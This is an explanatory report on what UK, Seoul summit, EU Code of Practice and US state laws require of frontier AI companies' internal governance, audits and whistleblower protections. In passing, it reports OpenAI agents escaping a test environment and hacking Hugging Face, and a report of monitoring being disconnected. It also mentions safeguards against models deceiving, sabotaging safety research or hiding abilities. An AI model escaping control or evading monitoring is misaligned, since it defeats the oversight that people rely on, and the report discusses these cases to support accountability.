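# What governments have asked of frontier AI companies' internal governance and accountability

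## What did the UK and the Seoul summit first ask of companies?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their internal governance determines who inside the company is responsible for severe risks from its models, who checks that person's work, and how staff can report concerns. Severe risks are risks of very large-scale harm, for instance from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or acts outside its operators' control.

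Governments began to state their expectations in October 2023, when the UK published a list of practices. Sixteen companies made promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither the list nor the promises have legal force. The European Union's code of practice followed in July 2025 and California's law SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

These texts all address a problem that better testing cannot solve. A company can test a model well, find a serious danger and still release it because nobody had the duty to act on the result, or the independence to report it candidly, or the authority to stop the launch.

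### Who does what inside a company

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in two weeks, and its testers find that the model can guide an untrained user through growing a dangerous virus. The manager in charge can add safeguards, delay the release, or go ahead. That manager is the risk owner, the person responsible for the activity that creates the risk and for keeping the risk acceptable. Risk owners know the product well, but they also have a launch date to meet and perhaps a bonus that depends on meeting it.

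For that reason a company may also keep an independent risk function, a team that does not report to the risk owner. In the example, this team would ask whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the proposed safeguards work. If it disagreed with the risk owner, it could take the matter to the chief executive.

The chief executive and senior officers run the business, which is the executive function. The board has the supervisory function of overseeing the executives. It can question their decision about the virus result and, as a last resort, replace them. But board members usually work part-time, and they learn much of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee.

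The board can also get information from internal audit, a unit inside the company that reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Internal auditors would check whether the virus test came before the release decision, whether the risk team saw the results, and whether anyone overruled that team and on what grounds. They would not repeat the test itself. External auditors do similar work from outside the company. A check by someone who does not run the process is called assurance. Auditors examine the company, unlike an outside laboratory that tests the model for dangerous abilities.

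Even with all this in place, managers can suppress a tester's finding before it reaches the company's leadership. Staff then need a way to report it without going through those managers.

### The UK's menu of October 2023

In September 2023, as the UK prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. On 27 October the government announced the replies in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), which names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's list of company policies also includes one from the start-up Inflection. The government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day as the announcement.

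The paper covers the same nine areas, which the government called processes:

- responsible capability scaling, a method for deciding in advance when a model is too risky to develop or release;
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- model reporting and information sharing;
- security, including the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
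- a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities;
- identifiers for AI-generated material;
- research on the risks of AI;
- prevention and monitoring of misuse;
- controls and audits of training data.

Governance is the last of seven practices under responsible capability scaling, rather than a separate process. The other six appear roughly in the order in which a company would use them. The company assesses a model's risks, sets thresholds that limit the risk it will accept, and commits to particular safeguards at each threshold. It then adapts the safeguards to the stage of deployment, prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready, and shares the details with government and other companies.

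The government wanted thresholds specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met one. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any set of tests to catch every risk reliably, and advised companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations as well. Weighing this evidence requires judgment, and the seventh practice covers who makes those judgments and who oversees them.

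The UK government proposed "robust and meaningful accountability mechanisms", which might include board sign-off for the scaling policy and named individuals accountable for key decisions. It put most emphasis on internal checks and balances, which might include a "thoughtful separation of roles" in risk management. It also asked for some form of verification, such as independent audits, to give outsiders more confidence that a company carries out its policy as intended. Under the separate process on information sharing, it suggested that companies explain their internal governance to the relevant authorities and update this account regularly, for example every 12 months. Companies could also publish a version without the sensitive details.

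In the virus example, the board would have approved the policy that governs the release, though not necessarily the release itself, and one named person would answer for the decision to launch. The separation of roles suggests an independent risk function, but the government did not specify which roles must be separate. The practice also does not include an internal audit unit that reports to the board, or a channel for employees to raise concerns. The vulnerability channel that the paper describes elsewhere is for outsiders who find flaws in a system.

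The government wrote little more than a sentence about outside checks of a company's own conduct, though it did observe that the market for third-party audits was still "nascent". It went into far more detail about outside testing of models. It wanted evaluators to be independent, have enough time, be able to retrain the model for testing purposes, and work on versions without safety measures.

Nothing in the paper was compulsory, so a company whose board never saw its scaling policy would not have breached any requirement. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", although it later did "suggest" two processes beyond those that companies had already accepted. It described the contents as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, which it said were best placed to judge what applied to them, and acknowledged that some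 of the measures might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

### What one company sent back

Anthropic answered the request in a letter of 5 October 2023, three weeks before the government's paper came out, and later published its nine answers as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The answer on governance, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, summarises the Responsible Scaling Policy that the company had issued on 19 September. The policy's central promise was to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever their capabilities advanced faster than the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures.

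Those procedures depended on a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet of practical use, and Anthropic placed its model Claude there. Level 3 was for systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, which it considered too far from the systems of the day.

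Anthropic's answer explained under what conditions the company would stop, but not who would decide that those conditions had been met. It named no role for the board, no accountable person and no audit. The answer was a short summary of a longer policy, so Anthropic may still have had such arrangements, but the omission shows how little the request required companies to disclose. Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and hoped that competitors would follow. It has since rewritten the policy, most heavily in version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

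The government's list gave outsiders a standard to measure companies against. In *Responsible Scaling*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with the UK guidance. They found that the policy mentioned contacting governments only in the narrow case where Anthropic was responding to a bad actor that was scaling dangerously fast. They wanted the company to state when it would alert the authorities to a risk, and to open both its test methods and its individual results to external scrutiny by level 3 at the latest.

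The IAPS researchers also pressed for thresholds that others could verify. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event with at least 1,000 deaths. In the literature IAPS surveyed on other industries, the highest probability that society tolerates for such events ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year, and the researchers thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed a higher risk. They wanted a government or industry body to eventually standardise such numbers, which would leave less to the company's judgment.

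### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Seven months after the UK paper, companies promised to do what the government had requested. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 companies that agreed to them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each was to publish a safety framework, its written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but some missed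 that deadline.

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened, when the UK government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the original 16.

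*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. In Commitments I to V, which fall under the outcome of managing risk effectively, companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay within them, decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the text, but it depends on the company's own assessment, because a company may proceed if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

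Commitment VI is therefore important. It is the only commitment under the outcome that companies are accountable for safe development and deployment, and it is one sentence long. It commits companies to adhering to commitments I to V, "including by developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

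An internal accountability and governance framework is, on an ordinary reading, a set of rules about who decides, who reports to whom and who answers for failure. A company would break the promise if it had no such rules, or if it wrote them once and never reviewed them. The promise does not specify what the rules must contain or who should review them. A framework under which the head of product approves every release and reviews the procedure each year would satisfy its wording.

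"Roles" and "responsibilities" mean that companies must assign particular tasks to someone. This is close to the idea of a risk owner, but the companies did not promise to name these people publicly, give them a particular level of seniority, or separate the person who judges the risk from the person who wants the launch. "Sufficient resources" is the most practical part, since a safety team without staff or computing power cannot do its work. Resources are sufficient if they allow the company to keep commitments I to V, and the company itself judges whether they do.

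In the announcement, the UK government described this as a commitment to "accountable governance structures". The sentence contains no duty for the board, no rule on independence, no internal or external audit and no penalty. On these points it is vaguer than the government's menu of the previous October, which mentioned board sign-off, named individuals, separated roles and independent audits, but which the companies had not signed.

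Commitments VII and VIII, under the transparency outcome, come closest to an external check. Companies agreed to publish how they implement commitments I to VI, including on governance, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and their adherence to it, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

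Several supporters the government quoted saw the commitments as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

### Where the two texts stand now

The next promises on frontier AI had a different focus. Companies made two voluntary commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The first was to gather evidence on how people use AI in practice, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) described the package as a framework for inclusive and multilingual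 AI. The package did not renew the Seoul commitments, and TIME reported that it made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts at coordination. The Seoul commitments remain in place, but they are voluntary and no body enforces them.

The 2023 paper has not become law in Britain either. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI developers, but the government had not introduced such legislation by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Pressure grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). He was asking for good internal governance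 without requiring it. The government also said it would explore stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It then tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of protection for whistleblowers. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that independent testing before release should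 not become a legal duty, and that a country which legislated alone might lose access to the most advanced models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

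## Who must answer for risk under the EU Code of Practice?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not mention boards, risk officers or auditors. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, mentions accountability and governance processes, but only as an example of how a company might manage risk.

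The detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the Code is voluntary, and many frontier AI companies have signed. Article 55 lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Other companies may use any other appropriate method, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code also informs how the European Commission assesses those other methods, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Regulators may therefore still compare a non-signatory's management structure with the one in the Code.

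The Code's drafters wrote that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the Act grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU lists in its Official Journal. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, could therefore accept that a signatory has followed the Code and still find a breach of Article 55.

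### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the chapter covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Under its first part, Measure 8.1, signatories must define four responsibilities:

- oversight, which means supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and keeping watch on how they manage the risk;
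- assurance, which means reporting to the board, or a similar independent body, on whether all this is adequate.

Signatories must assign these responsibilities across five levels of the organisation: the board in its supervisory function, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit unit, and external ones such as an auditing firm. The last two levels are required only "if available", and the allocation need only suit the company's structure and complexity. A signatory must therefore cover all four responsibilities but has considerable freedom over who gets them.

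The Code of Practice also describes a four-part arrangement that is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1. A signatory that adopts all four parts, as appropriate to the risks from its models, does not have to defend its choice of structure. A signatory with a different structure may also comply, but it has to show that its structure fulfils the measure. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, can use a lighter version.

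| Responsibility | Arrangement presumed sufficient | Lighter version for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one board member |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, and who delegate parts of it to operational managers | No lighter version |
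| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities | At least one executive, with no stated bar on running them |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit unit or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the process, for example by approving the company's review of its safety framework |

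In the virus example, the presumed arrangement makes the head of product the risk owner. The chief risk officer, who has no product to ship, assesses the risk and monitors how the head of product responds. Afterwards, the head of internal audit can tell the board's risk committee whether the process worked.

The bar on one executive holding both jobs is the firmest rule in Commitment 8. Neither the UK paper nor the Seoul commitments went that far. But the rule is part of the presumed arrangement, so a signatory could in principle let one executive hold both jobs and argue that its structure has another safeguard.

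A company can comply fully with Measure 8.1 and still leave its chief risk officer in a weak position, because the measure gives the officer no veto over a release and no guaranteed access to the board. If the chief executive sides with the head of product, the officer's objection fails unless the board committee happens to hear of it. The measure also sets no test for whether an "independent body" is independent enough to replace a board committee.

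### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. These resources are staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. In the example, the risk officer would need biologists, a budget for outside testers, the raw results of the original test, and enough computing power to run it again.

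The company must provide all four, in amounts "appropriate" to the systemic risks. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. This is still vague, but unlike the Seoul promise of "sufficient resources", it refers to what other companies do, so the AI Office has a basis for comparison.

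Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate steps so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way. The rest of the measure lists seven examples of what this looks like. In such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff. Employees can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess it have enough independence and the right incentives to be unbiased. Anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. Employees use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

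The final example is non-retaliation, which the drafters define broadly to cover dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. It protects people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Because non-retaliation is only an indicator of a healthy risk culture, a company that demoted the tester who reported the virus result would not automatically break Measure 8.3, although it would struggle to claim that its risk culture was healthy. The tester has firmer protection under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the Act extends to reports of infringements of the Act and which the Code leaves intact.

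### What the AI Office can see

A signatory must describe its allocation of responsibilities in its safety framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. In the virus example, the company would by then have written down who is responsible for the decision. Confirmation requires only the approvals set out in the company's own governance procedures, so the company decides whose approval is needed.

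Signatories give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from it.

The company must assess its framework at least every 12 months after the model's release, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the framework or its own adherence to it, for instance after a serious incident or a near miss. The assessment must address whether the framework is adequate for the risks expected over the next 12 months. It must also list every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and include a plan to correct the problem where further departures are likely. If the head of product had released the virus-capable model against the framework's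 rules, the company should record that in this assessment. But the company carries out the assessment itself, and Measure 1.3 does not require an outsider to take part.

A written allocation of responsibility shows the AI Office who should have acted, but not what they did. GovAI finds limited visibility into how providers monitor and escalate emerging biological risk findings before and after release. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues more broadly that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

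The complaint is partly overstated for signatories, who must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation and show them to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore ask who approved the launch after the virus result, and why. But it would have to know enough to ask, and the answers would not be public.

### How the Commission's study reads the commitment

Phrases such as "as suitable" and "if available" leave companies unsure how much they have to do. On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office released a European Commission study of this problem, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The official record lists no individual authors, only a corporate author, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office.

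This makes the study an official publication, but not law. The record describes a report that answers a research question and offers practical recommendations, and does not present it as formal guidance from the AI Office. The distinction matters because signatories have agreed to read the Code in accordance with any such guidance.

The study covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. On its reading, providers must both define and allocate the four responsibilities. Its legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a burden should not exceed what its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should have practical effect). From this analysis and from practice in other safety-critical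 industries, the study derives implementation priorities for each measure, along with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

These methods can support different conclusions, for example about internal audit. On the ordinary meaning of "if available", a company without an internal audit unit need not create one. But assurance is one of the four responsibilities that every signatory must assign, and *effet utile* counts against a reading that lets a large company's board hear only from the managers it is supposed to oversee. Proportionality supports a simpler solution for a start-up than for a company with thousands of employees.

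### What an internal audit unit could examine

A company that sets up such a unit has to decide what it should audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked through the options with Commitment 8 in mind. Internal audit goes back to the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. Frontier AI companies pay outsiders to test particular models and to certify their information security, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone checks the governance of the whole company or its compliance with its own safety framework.

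They distinguish model-level, system-level and governance-level audits. In the virus example, a model-level audit would examine whether the test reflected what the model can really do and whether the safeguards withstand determined users. A system-level audit would examine who has access to the unreleased model, whether the company would notice misuse, and how well it protects the model's weights. A governance-level audit would examine how the company reached its release decision.

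Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most direct source of evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases. Findings from these audits also go out of date fastest, because users keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Governance-level audits score low on cost and disruption, and their findings last longest, since reporting lines change less often than models. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not results from trials in companies. If they are right, governance-level audits, which bear most directly on Commitment 8, are also the cheapest. But a company that did only these audits could certify an excellent procedure for acting on test results without discovering that the results were wrong. Combining all the levels gives the most durable assurance but costs the most.

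Outside auditors are more independent and therefore more credible, but each one given access to technical details adds to the risk of a leak. The researchers see advantages in a mixed model, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in external specialists and controls how much each can see. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts pose little security risk, but they cannot tell whether staff follow the policies. To check this, they need interviews, incident records and, for some questions, logs and code.

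Audits are also hard to time. The paper cites an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases before it was finished. More frequent audits would catch more, but would take time from the safety staff who have to test the next model. Whatever the schedule, an auditor may find it hard to stay independent in a young company where the founders still dominate.

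### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

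Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so the limit is 3% for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

These fines apply to breaches of the Act, and a breach of the Code is not in itself an offence. If a signatory had no risk committee, the Commission would probably have to argue that the company had therefore failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires, which is harder to prove than a missing document. The Commission can fine a company solely for ignoring a formal demand for information, so such demands may be the more practical tool for questions about governance.

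The AI Office needs enough people to use these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, which would need still more staff. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened a whistleblower tool that lets employees go directly to the regulator if their managers suppress a finding.

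The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the subjects in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

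Neither account mentions boards, risk owners, internal audit or any other part of Commitment 8. Questions about Article 55 could extend to governance, since the drafters based Commitment 8 on that article, but it is not known whether the requests did. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the requests. She said they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close dialogue with them.

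## What do California and the states that followed it require inside a company?

The EU Code describes who should oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risk, but California lets each company decide this and then holds it to what it has written. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

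The framework covers catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The virus example from earlier sections fits this definition.

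### A promise the company writes for itself

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", meaning the other parts of the framework, such as setting thresholds, applying safeguards and responding to incidents. A framework that left out governance would be incomplete, and the state can penalise a company for publishing one. But the law does not specify which practices are good enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislative session ended, says the bill as a whole "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

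Item 4 requires the company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. In the virus example, the framework has to explain how the company uses the test result in that decision. It does not have to name the person who decides or commit the company to stopping the launch if the result is bad.

How much the law requires of a company therefore depends on how the company words its own framework. If it promises that the chief risk officer will approve every release after a positive virus test, a launch without that approval breaks state law. If it promises only that management will "consider" the result, almost any decision complies. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. Publishing the framework gives the company a reason to be specific, because customers, journalists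 and competitors can see how little it has promised.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a rule and release a model under the new rule before disclosing the change.

Two other duties make it harder for a company to publish a framework without following it. A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The ban is not limited to official documents, so it could apply to a company that claims in a blog post to have had independent safety reviews that never took place. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its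 internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

### Who can raise an alarm

SB 53 is much more specific about whistleblowers than about management. Its main protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The in-house tester who found the virus result would very probably qualify, but a sales engineer who came across it in a shared folder probably would not. Contractors do not qualify, so a tester from an outside laboratory has no protection under these rules.

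SB 53 bars a company from retaliating against covered employees, or using a contract or policy to silence them, when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These protections do not cover reports to journalists.

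The second ground is broader than it looks because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. In June 2025, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom had pointed out that a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law, and that many whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct. The change also helps employees outside the covered group, since California's general whistleblower statute already protects staff who report legal violations. Their protection is weaker when they see a serious danger but no violation.

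The burden of proof favours a covered employee who sues. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons independent of the report. A court can block the punishment while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

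Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

This is the only provision in SB 53 that guarantees the board any information. In the virus example, the launch is two weeks away, so directors who rely on the quarterly report might not learn of the tester's warning until the model has been public for two months.

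### Penalties and the first public allegation

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether one missing approval that affects three models is one violation or three.

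In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

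OpenAI replied that it was in compliance and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had written in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

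The dispute exposes a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the sentence, applied it and then explained what it had meant. If a court accepted such explanations, companies could narrow a promise when it became inconvenient. A court could instead treat the explanation as a material change to the framework, which the company would have to publish and justify.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have met California's definition only on other grounds, for instance if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Prosecutors can also use older laws. In August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated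 state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They cited a report that someone had disconnected the monitoring systems in earlier tests. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined the group, although the state was not one of the three that had passed frontier AI laws by July.

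### What California dropped on the way

California nearly adopted much firmer governance rules a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in August 2024, and Newsom then vetoed it. It contained three duties that SB 53 lacks:

- Developers would have had to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed the safety protocol, and for monitoring and reporting on its implementation.
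- From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, including whether the senior personnel had real power. The company would have published a redacted report and given the attorney general the full version on request.
- The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual compliance statement to the attorney general and described how he or she had verified it.

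The signature would have mattered most in the virus example, because an officer who has to list the materials behind a signed statement has a personal reason to ask for the test results before the launch. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, even if the company's own protocol allowed it.

In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly committee quoted, Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and was not based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not object to auditors or signatures in those parts, but the veto blocked the governance duties along with the rest of the bill.

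SB 53 began as a narrower bill and was narrowed further in its last weeks. Until September 2025, it would have required annual third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The audits were to start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The late amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with the confidential summaries. The committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and noted that the audits had matched the advice of Newsom's own experts, who had stressed independent evaluation.

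### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of its text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the third such state law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both laws copy, almost word for word, California's list of subjects that a company's framework must cover, including the line on internal governance.

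| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Annual, from 2026 | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Designated senior personnel | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required, but auditors assess them |
| Signed compliance statement | Annual | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Employees, some contractors and unpaid advisers | Covered employees | None | Covered employees |
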